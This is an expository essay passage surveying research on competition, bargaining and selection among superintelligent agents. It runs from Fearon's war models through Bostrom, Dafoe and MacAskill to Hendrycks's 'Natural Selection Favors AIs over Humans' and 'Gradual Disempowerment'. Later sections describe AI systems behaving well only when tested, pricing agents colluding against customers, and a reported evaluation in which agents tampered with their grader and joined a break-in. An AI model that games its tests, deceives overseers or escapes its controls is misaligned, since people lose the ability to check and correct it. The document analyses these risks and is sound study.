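In the third row, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 140%. They can't both be right, and if they compared what they knew, they could correct the error and find a deal. But Fearon argues that each side also has a reason to mislead the other. A power that seems stronger or more willing to fight than it is will get better terms, so its rival has no reason to believe what it says.

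He uses the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

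War can also break out when both sides agree on who is stronger. Suppose the favoured side doesn't know how much its rival would suffer in a war. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 30% of the prize, and a 40% chance that it is only 10%. It can safely demand 70%. If it demands 90% instead, a rival with high costs will give in, and a rival with low costs will fight, leaving the favoured side with 50% on average. The bolder demand is worth

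0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

so a rational power will make it and accept a 40% risk of war.

Superintelligent agents might avoid some of the mistakes humans make in judging relative strength. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had concluded from a rival's firmness that they had overestimated their own chances of winning. He suspected that errors of judgement might cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. Better reasoning would reduce such errors, but it would not remove the incentive to bluff.

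### Promises that nobody can enforce

Rivals with no secrets may still be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't build trust by starting small and punishing cheats, because the first betrayal kills the victim, who then can't punish the cheat.

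In the fourth row of the table, attacking first raises the favoured side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. No division of the prize then keeps both sides from attacking. In general, this happens when the advantage of attacking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. This gives a precise condition for Torres's claim that fear rewards striking first. If distance favours the defender, as Cirkovic and others expect, the condition is not met and there is more room for a deal. Fearon doubted that leaders had ever faced a pure case of this problem, even in 1914, and thought it more likely that the advantage of attacking first makes other causes of war worse.

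He considered fear of a rival's growth more important. Assadi explains this with the 60% example. If the two sides divide the prize 60–40, in line with their chances in a war, the favoured side grows stronger because it now controls 60% of the disputed resources, and nothing stops it from demanding more later.

Fearon's model shows when the weaker side would rather fight immediately. Suppose the prize produces an income forever, and both sides care enough about the future that the first year's income makes up only 10% of the prize's total value. The winner of a war gets the whole prize, and fighting again costs each side 10% of the total. If the weaker side fights now, it can expect 40% − 10% = 30% of the total.

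Now suppose that after a year the favoured side's chance of winning will rise to 70%. It could buy peace until then by giving its rival the entire first year's income. But it can't bind itself to be generous later, and once it is stronger it can push its rival down to 20% of all future income. By waiting, the weaker side gets at most

10% + 20% × 90% = 28%

This is less than 30%, so the weaker side attacks to avoid a bad peace, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. Both sides would have been better off if they could have fixed the 60–40 split permanently.

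In this example, the weaker side attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise above about 68%. If both sides are more patient, a smaller shift can cause war. When the first year's income is only 1% of the total value, a rise from 60% to 61% is enough, because the stronger side can hand over so little before it gains its advantage. This complicates Christiano's hope that selection will favour agents who care about the distant future, since such agents would have more reason to fight over small but lasting changes in power.

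A slower rise leaves more time for payments. The rising power can also give away part of what makes it strong. In European politics, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, and Fearon thinks this made the rivals less tempted to attack. While technology is improving quickly, one discovery could change the odds of winning a war by far more than a few percentage points. Such sudden shifts in power should become less common after technology stops improving.

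Territory can cause the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two sides fought a destructive war that neither wanted. But Fearon noted that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in military strength. A galaxy can be transferred one star at a time, so it may be easier to divide peacefully than a coast where a single fortress is vital to defense.

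### Could machines prove that they will keep their word?

Future technology might solve both problems. Assadi suggests that rivals could use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. At present a country would struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without revealing information that would make them easier to destroy. If it could prove this safely, its rival would have less reason to attack.

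Machines might also make more reliable promises than people. An AI could show its code to a rival, and rewrite itself so that it would always honour an agreement. In the example above, the growing power would make itself permanently content with 60%, so the weaker side would have no reason to attack. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to become so good at keeping commitments to each other that a group of them would behave like a single agent.

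An agent without such power over its own motives could put valuable property in escrow and lose it if it cheated. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed this for environmental treaties. The deposit would have to be worth more than the agent could gain by cheating. In the example, the stronger side could raise its share from 60% to 80%, so the deposit would need to be worth more than 20% of all future income. Somebody would also have to keep the deposit safe from its owner, who might become strong enough to take it back.

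Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. Each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design. Assadi doubts that either side could safely assume this, and cites a programming contest as evidence.

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks harmless to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on an imaginary treaty between two nuclear powers. Inspectors would measure an object, and a program would compare it with a real warhead and output only "yes" or "no", so that the inspectors learned no secrets. The contestants had to make the program pass its tests but later accept fakes, so that a country could take credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning program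 changed how many bytes of data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

The researcher Lennart Heim told Assadi that this trick might have failed in a language that lets programmers prove mathematically what their code does. But such a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. The two sides could still misunderstand what the specification allowed, and one of them could exploit the mistake.

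Assadi also warns that AI systems built from neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned weights, may not understand their own "code" much better than we understand our brains. Showing that code to a rival would then prove little, and an AI that couldn't find its own goals couldn't reliably rewrite them. He allows that such systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read so that others would trust them. But an agent that is easy to read can't bluff or hide a war plan, so it may not want to become readable before its rivals do.

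Even perfect bargaining would protect only the parties to it. If two superintelligent powers want land where other people live, they can agree to divide it without fighting. To protect themselves, the people living there would need something to offer or some way to resist.

### An AI that learned alone

An AI might also be bad at dealing with others because of how its makers trained it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers mostly train AI against a world that doesn't react, using a fixed collection of text, a scoring model that no longer changes, and tests that stay the same however good the AI gets. Other people and machines appear only as patterns to predict. The paper calls this approach solipsistic, after the belief that only one's own mind exists.

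After its release, the AI has to deal with others who respond to what it does. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three restaurant-booking systems in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, restaurants that are officially full have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done what its makers wanted.

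The formal version of the argument splits the effect of further training into two parts:

change in real performance = direct gain from exploiting a pattern + effect of other agents' responses

If the responses hurt the AI more than training directly helps it, training makes it score better on old data but perform worse in the world. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining. Their proof assumes that the responses are harmful and large enough to outweigh the direct gain, so it shows how training can backfire but not how often it will.

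Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not rely on predicting how everyone would respond, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data and its rivals would change their behaviour once they knew it was predicting them. If it tried to model their model of its thinking, it would have to stop somewhere, and a clever rival could exploit whatever it left out. They add that people may reject decisions they had no part in, even if the underlying predictions are correct.

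They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones, which is more than keeping the peace between two powers. They cite language models that retaliate without forgiveness in repeated games, which is a bad sign for peace. But they also cite AI pricing agents that learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. Those agents coordinated with each other, and their customers paid higher prices as a result. Machines that learned separately may therefore be able to make deals with each other while harming everyone else.

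Trivedi and colleagues don't expect competition to correct this automatically. Selection can favour cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. But AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or release them under another name. A victim may then be unable to tell who cheated, like the victims of the interstellar attacks Torres describes.

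They recommend testing AI systems among people and machines that adapt to them, and designing rules and institutions along with the systems. This could make an AI better at bargaining and less likely to start a war by misjudging its rivals. But if a rival were about to become much stronger and could not commit to keeping an agreement, even an expert bargainer might do better by attacking first.

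## What could hold competition back (2004–2025)

Two powers that can't trust each other's promises would both be safer if somebody stronger could enforce those promises. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2004 by thinking about selection instead of war. He thought that if competition would, by default, replace eudaemonic agents with ruthless ones, people could either stop ruthless types from appearing or change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents became fitter.

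### Keeping ruthless types out

Copying errors are relatively easy to prevent. An upload can check that a copy matches the original before running it. Engineers could also encrypt the control software of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would destroy it.

But ruthless types can arise without copying errors. Uploads that exchange mental modules may produce combinations nobody foresaw. A mind that gains a new ability, matures or encounters a new idea may start to care only about growth. To prevent all this, a society would have to ban enhancement, experiments and social change. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

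Even a perfect ban would come too late if, as Bostrom assumed, some people alive today would copy themselves without limit once they could. They would have to disappear from the population before the ban could work, and he saw no practical and ethical way to achieve that. He thought prevention could still play a supporting role where the harm is clear and easy to prevent. For example, a law might forbid building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

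### Changing what pays

Fitness depends on an agent's surroundings, including laws, customs and other people's attitudes. Because a society's rules partly determine who is strong, Bostrom rejected the idea that helping eudaemonic agents means supporting the weak.

The crudest rule would ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but this would give up all the wealth outsourcing creates. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth keeping. Agents would then outsource only where it brings the greatest returns.

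A small tax can be enough. Suppose that the outsourcers' wealth grows by 10% a year and the eudaemonic agents' wealth by 5%. Without a tax, the eudaemonic share shrinks towards zero. If a government takes a fraction t of the outsourcers' wealth at the end of each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, their share settles at

1.10 × t / (1.10 − 1.05)

A tax of 1% keeps their share at 22%, and a tax of 2% keeps it at 44%. But the government has to be able to collect the tax, possibly from agents far cleverer than its officials.

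Bostrom aimed to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total above zero. Some agents without an inner life could add to it, so he did not want to eliminate them all. The rules need to restrain only the types that would reduce the total.

### What markets would miss

An economist might object that none of this is necessary, because people who value a good life can pay for one themselves. Governments don't usually tax investment just to encourage people to enjoy their money. Eudaemonic agents could invest in mindless but productive companies and live well on the profits. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that investing this way would protect them.

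Ruthless agents that became immensely powerful might steal property through a coup or a series of small attacks, or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more to theft than they gained from it because they would be less productive.

Eudaemonic agents may also change their values or have descendants who don't share them. Suppose that one in a thousand lost interest in a good life in each generation and nobody moved the other way. Half would have lost interest after about 693 generations, which is less than two years for uploads that copy themselves daily. Bostrom suggested that an upload could appoint a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, to oversee an upgrade and reverse it if it changed the upload in a way the original would not have approved. This would slow the drift, but only among agents that wanted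 to stay as they were.

The last reason is free-riding. If a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. The eudaemonic type could then disappear even though everyone would have preferred that they all pay into a conservation fund. Free-riding is a narrower problem than theft or drift. An agent that enjoys its own life has a private reason to keep paying for it, so free-riding mainly threatens agents who don't exist yet and can't pay for themselves.

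### Joining the winning side

Bostrom thought it was not at all certain that the less efficient type would die out if property rights collapsed into a general war for resources, although ecology would suggest this. Alliances could include both eudaemonic and ruthless agents, so the war would probably not pit one type against the other.

Advanced agents might also be able to join an alliance permanently by letting their allies scan their minds and control their motives. At the start of the war, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the coalition that eventually won. They would then be safe forever, because their allies would be unable to turn on them.

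For this to work, the eudaemonic agents must have something to offer while the coalitions are still recruiting, and no one can use a weapon that kills everyone. Those who chose the losing side would get nothing. Bostrom offered the exception only to show that extinction would not be inevitable. The winning coalition would also be a kind of singleton, and he thought it would be better to create a singleton without fighting the war first.

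### Why a local remedy fails

A country that taxes ruthless agents still has to compete with countries that don't. In the example above, the 1% tax lowers the whole economy's growth to 8.9% a year, because the eudaemonic agents who receive the money grow more slowly. A rival that started with the same wealth and grew at 10% a year would be 2.7 times as rich after a century and about 23,000 times as rich after a thousand years.

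Competition between countries would therefore bring selection back. Bostrom added that a country that foresaw its decline might abandon its eudaemonic policies even before a rival overtook it.

A singleton could accept slower growth because it would have no outside rivals. It would still need to prevent challenges from within, perhaps through separate tax codes for different types of agent and a ban on the most dangerous ones. Otherwise it could leave people largely alone. In his note on singletons, Bostrom described a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people hardly notice in daily life.

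Order would be hardest to keep in space, where colonists soon travel out of reach. Bostrom's answer was to give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including one requiring the colonist's descendants to share that desire. The colonists would check new generations more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. A singleton could wait to settle space until it had mastered these methods. He regarded this as basically a technical problem, but it requires faithful successors, which critics of the waiting strategy doubt anyone could guarantee.

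### Dafoe names value erosion

The political scientist Allan Dafoe brought the argument into the study of AI policy in his research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). He listed "systematic value erosion from competition" as one of four possible sources of catastrophe from advanced AI, along with lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human values. He used "value erosion" to mean that competitors repeatedly face a steep trade-off between what they ultimately care about and what would bring them more power and wealth.

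In *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title, Dafoe (2020) shortened the name to "value erosion" and explained it using the race to build AI. A developer in a close race is tempted to cut corners on safety. Dafoe pointed out that competitors are under the same pressure to give up anything else that makes them less effective. His possible present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies, which global economic competition may be eroding. He feared that, in the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that spread might be ones that lock in bad values.

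This sort of harm can happen without anyone being malicious or careless. Dafoe compared it to the effects of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. Nobody could have prevented all this just by being more careful. If value erosion works the same way, replacing a reckless leader would achieve little, because the successor would face the same trade-offs.

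In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) addressed the common objection that technology and competition have advanced together for centuries, yet most people now live longer and more freely than their ancestors did. Dafoe answered that earlier revolutions, such as the spread of farming, did not obviously make life better. The gains since the Industrial Revolution may have come because machines made human workers more productive, and because countries that wanted wealth and power needed educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could end these gains if it replaced workers more than it helped them and if governments no longer needed their citizens' support.

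Value erosion becomes more likely as human labour loses value, so this is the change to watch, although the reply doesn't show that the good trend will end. Dafoe also thought that because value erosion is slow, it might be easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but that people might equally never pay it enough attention.

The chapter gives an example of how foreign competition can weaken a rule at home. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress show that he planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

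### Assadi's three barriers

In 2023 Assadi widened the list of remedies to three. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but nearly everyone dislikes. Independent powers could agree to avoid such practices without a world government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors.

A world government might form by agreement or by conquest. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain and raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar leap by a country that already has 15% might raise its share to 95%, which could be enough to conquer everyone else. A country might also be able to do this if its rivals stagnated, or if it alone had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles.

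Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. One of his reasons was that human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. Assadi accepts the trend but notes that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government also might not last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

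His example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s its members limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. They watched for cheats and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also worked together on a larger scale, for example to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

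These cases are much easier than an agreement between powers with superintelligent machines. A fisher who cheated in Alanya gained a good day's fishing, but a power that secretly broke an agreement about advanced AI might gain a permanent lead. Dafoe thinks military AI will probably be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because it is difficult to separate from peaceful uses. A country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack can also stop building weapons at little risk, because it gains little from its 300th warhead, while each improvement in AI may continue to bring a large advantage.

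Agreement would be easier if the powers wanted the same things, and Assadi considers several reasons why they might. People usually care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, so people in a wealthier world might be less willing to risk a fight over resources. But this is a fact about human psychology, and a locust would always want more resources. Some political disagreements might disappear as people learned more about which policies work. People might also converge on the same moral values after enough reflection, whether or not objective moral truths exist. Assadi leaves these possibilities open.

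A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement. Before ships could reliably cross the open ocean, farmers could not reach some hunter-gatherers on remote islands. These may have included the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers. The distances between galaxies might one day protect people in a similar way. However, the islanders lost their protection when ships improved, so a defensive advantage has to last.

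### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi turns the three barriers into an inequality:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

For someone who thinks that each barrier has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Less confidence raises it quickly:

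| Chance that each barrier holds if the earlier ones fail | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 51.2% |

Assadi uses these figures to argue that people need to be very confident about at least one barrier, or fairly confident about several, before they can dismiss an evolutionary future. He doesn't recommend any of the figures themselves.

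The word "given" matters because the barriers may fail for related reasons. If no world government forms because the great powers distrust each other, they will probably find it difficult to cooperate in other ways too. If this lowered the chance of strong coordination from 80% to 40%, the result would be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 2.4%, which is three times as high. The failure of one barrier can also be evidence that another will hold. Strong defences might prevent any country from conquering the world, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence has the advantage.

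As Assadi states, the product is a lower bound only if competition always wins when all three barriers are absent. He finds it hard to see how else people could prevent an evolutionary future, but there are some possible ways. Competition might lead to a world that people would have chosen anyway, for instance if joyful workers turned out to be the most productive. Rivals might also make limited agreements that fall short of strong coordination but still protect what people care about most.

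Let w be the chance that competition wins when all three barriers are absent. Then

P(evolutionary future) = product × w + P(evolutionary future although a barrier exists)

If the product is 12.5% and w is 50%, the first term is only 6.25%. The second term is probably above zero, because a world government makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. It might ignore slow changes, or collapse after those changes had become hard to reverse. The true probability could therefore be lower or higher than the product.

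Assadi also adjusts for the possibility that people die out, or lose power to uncontrolled AI, before competition can shape the future. If the chance of this is 20%, a conditional estimate of 12.5% falls to 10%. His definition of an evolutionary future includes good outcomes that almost nobody would have chosen, so even the adjusted figure is not the probability of a bad outcome.

He is doubtful about how much anyone could do. The benefit of trying to prevent value erosion is

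P(value erosion) − P(value erosion if people make an effort)

This difference may be small, because value erosion is most likely in a world where leaders have little power to resist competition. But this argument may underestimate what early action could achieve. In Hanson's race through space, for example, an agreement could work before the settlers left, though nobody could enforce one afterwards.

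### Institutions that could last

All three barriers have to survive for a very long time. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays about how to improve the future beyond avoiding extinction, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that institutions have not lasted that long so far, but that advanced AI might change this. Critics of efforts to improve the future in this way say that the effects will fade over time, because civilisation is always changing.

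Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of the same series, answers them. It argues that an unpredictable process can still settle, as a roulette ball always does. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, could remove these limits.

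A dominant power could train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. The power would give the AGI control of the police and army, or make sure that every military and police machine obeyed the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all, and it would sometimes restart the original version to check whether the goals of later versions had changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the American constitution.

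Such a system could give Bostrom's singleton the means it needs to keep the same rules for millions of years while everything else changes. Two independent powers could also use it to enforce a treaty, which would help prevent the broken promises that can lead to war. Each would have to verify that all the other's police and military machines obeyed the treaty. That would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now.

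A government would not need all this technology on its first day. The Forethought essay describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Whether it can last forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If that risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually.

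Outside competitors could also end its rule. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to an earlier version of the argument. He said that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. If he is right, even a perfectly stable government could only postpone that competition, though a billion years is long enough for a great many good or bad lives.

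### The danger of keeping the wrong rules

An AGI that enforces a constitution would protect a cruel one just as reliably as a kind one. The Forethought essay describes a scenario in which Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, his government could have lasted indefinitely. Dictators might also design their subjects to approve of them, and would then not need surveillance because nobody would want to rebel.

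Several things that limit bad governments today would disappear under a singleton. Bostrom notes that when one country stagnates, others may overtake or invade it. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. All of these correctives rely on other countries, and most involve some competition, so if a singleton went bad, there would be nobody outside to correct it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger.

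Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who gives a further reason why a world dictatorship could be stable. A dictator with foreign rivals has to allow some new ideas, or the country falls behind. A world dictator could forbid all change, which is easier than identifying the particular changes that threaten the regime. Assadi therefore suggests that it may be better to promote coordination between independent powers than to promote world government.

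A world of many powers could also make a bad order permanent. If defence is strong enough to let eudaemonic agents keep their star systems forever, it also protects any tyrants who own them. The future would then depend heavily on how people first divided up space. If every system went to whoever arrived first, the groups that were strongest at that moment would keep their advantage. An auction would favour whoever was richest.

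Even well-meaning founders could make moral mistakes that are never corrected. Some moral progress may happen because older generations die and younger ones think differently, and this could stop if people can live forever or choose their children's values. MacAskill therefore warns against committing now to any particular vision of an ideal future. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought.

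His proposals include explicitly temporary commitments, which would leave room to correct mistakes but could protect against value erosion only while they lasted. If an agreement expired while some powers were still willing to sacrifice everything for growth, the others would have to renew it or start competing again.

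## Competition among AI systems, firms and states (2023–2026)

Companies and governments are already competing over AI, and no worldwide agreement obliges them to protect what people value. People copy, modify and replace AI systems every day, though Hanson's colonists and copied human minds remain hypothetical. Since 2023, several writers have therefore asked whether ordinary commercial and military rivalry could start the kind of selection that earlier authors expected in the far future.

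### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued that competition between superintelligent agents could destroy valuable life. He wrote the paper for a wide audience a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds spread faster than others (differential fitness).

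Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet these conditions. An army, a company and a private person want different things from an AI, so developers build and adapt many kinds. New versions resemble old ones because developers start from an existing model, reuse its training data or imitate a rival's product. Some systems also win more users than others, and a successful design can spread further when rivals copy it. Hendrycks compares AI systems to web browsers. Google's Chrome was so successful that Microsoft, which gave up Internet Explorer in 2022, built that browser's replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

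But browsers also meet these conditions, and nobody fears them. Hendrycks's argument therefore also depends on the claim that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. This definition is broad enough to include an AI that puts somebody out of work by automating a task, so many "selfish" systems would be no threat to humanity.

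In his view, the dangerous ones would come from pressure on firms. He describes a hypothetical company that tells its AI to plan a marketing campaign without breaking the law. A less responsible competitor changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI may behave like the first most of the time, but it has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Other firms copy it or lose business. Supervisors check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction their employers drop the checks to save money. Later they give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

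An AI that is hard to switch off also has an advantage, even if it has no desire to survive. If two systems do similar work and one is tightly integrated into a company's daily operations, managers will be quicker to remove the other.

Hendrycks saw an early version of this trade-off in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning was much harder to inspect. Developers then accepted even less control with language models, whose abilities often surprised their makers. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems became selfish.

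Like Alexander, Hendrycks thought that competition among minds able to edit themselves could eliminate every value except competitive success. He called this "fitness convergence". The AIs themselves might suffer, because they would be stuck in a permanent arms race. He did not expect them to spare humans out of mutual interest, since people would soon have little to offer them. Lo and Zhao have since studied this situation in a formal model.

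### Who does the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They accept that AI systems may meet them, but point out that nobody directs evolution in the wild, whereas engineers look ahead, borrow features from unrelated systems and sometimes redesign a product from scratch. They compare this to domestication. In a popular version for the website Human Progress, Boudry writes that most dog breeds are gentle because for thousands of years people have stopped dogs that attacked humans from breeding.

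Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix to his paper. Developers do choose which systems to copy, but they do so while competing with each other. If one company rejects an effective but unscrupulous AI, another can sell it and take the customers. On this view, he wrote, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". By the time people discover a system's faults, they may also depend on it too heavily to remove it.

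The Price equation, a general formula for evolution that Hendrycks cites, helps to locate the disagreement. Write z for how much of a trait a system has, w for the number of copies it leaves, and Δz for how much those copies differ from it in the trait. From one generation to the next, the average level of the trait changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance in the first term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term, an average over all systems, covers changes between a system and its copies, including any repairs by developers.

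Suppose half of all AI systems have weak constraints and leave an average of 1.1 copies each, while the strict ones leave one. Selection alone raises the share of weakly constrained systems from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If developers find and repair 5% of the weakly constrained copies in every generation, that share settles at 45%. If they repair more than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, the weakly constrained systems die out. But if a weakly constrained system leaves twice as many copies as a strict one, developers have to repair more than half of the weakly constrained copies in every generation to eliminate them.

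Developers could overcome a small competitive advantage with modest effort if they could tell which systems needed repair, but Hendrycks doubts that they always could. Volkswagen once installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests, and an intelligent AI might likewise behave well only when tested. Each repair also removes whatever made the system competitive, so a developer in a close race has a reason to make fewer repairs.

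The effect of competition also depends on who gets hurt. Customers don't want an AI that cheats them, so competition among sellers rewards systems that are useful to their owners. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation, which has become very safe even though airlines compete fiercely. One reason is that a crash harms the airline as well as its passengers. But an AI that helps its owner by harming strangers could sell very well. Boudry notes that some people breed pit bulls and rottweilers to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their guardians, so the comparison between AI and dogs is more reassuring for the owners of AI systems than for everyone else.

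Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that superintelligent AIs would be gravely dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry still takes this possibility seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he called the neglect of the evolutionary argument strange because, he argued, selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures and works as well in silicon as in carbon. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he writes that researchers who study "evolvable AI" also distinguish between cases where humans control reproduction and cases where they don't, and warn that evolving AI might become dangerous long before it was as intelligent as a human.

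Some AI systems are already difficult to restrain. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that agents can defeat their makers' controls, but breaking out of a test doesn't show that they can reproduce without human help.

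### How a state could stop needing its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI stayed loyal to its owner. Like Dafoe, Kulveit and colleagues think governments have served citizens fairly well partly because they depended on those citizens, and they argue that the same is true of economies and cultures. Voters and consumers also steer these systems on purpose, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

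In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow and roast coffee for customers who can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they earn wages. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every job, most of them lose that income. Each firm still has a reason to replace its workers, and any firm that refuses risks losing to one that doesn't. Culture could also stop depending on people. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

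The process is clearest in the case of states. A government funded by workers' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. Suppose that raising and schooling a child costs the treasury $100,000, and the adult later pays $300,000 in taxes. Even a ruler who cares only about power will pay for the school. If AI then drives wages down so far that the adult pays only $50,000, the same ruler will close it. A kinder government could keep the school open by taxing AI companies, but each child would now cost it a net $50,000, and a rival state that closed its schools could spend that much on data centres or weapons instead.

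Rulers have also needed soldiers and police officers, who come from the population. They can refuse to fire on it, or they can stand aside while others overthrow the government. Machines could take over their work, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it began. States would find this technology hard to reject, because a country that relied on human soldiers and officials might fall behind its rivals.

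Elections could continue even as politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would find it harder to understand decisions, let alone challenge them, and the government would lose little by ignoring the public. It could then take away people's rights at much less risk to its income or security.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that these governments can more easily ignore ordinary people because they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy with generous public services, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives.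 However, oil has reduced only Norway's need for tax revenue. Its judges, soldiers and civil servants are still people, so it has not faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Kulveit and colleagues object that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. People who opposed the government might then risk losing their only income. The payments could keep people comfortable for as long as the government chose to make them, but would give it no new reason to continue. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

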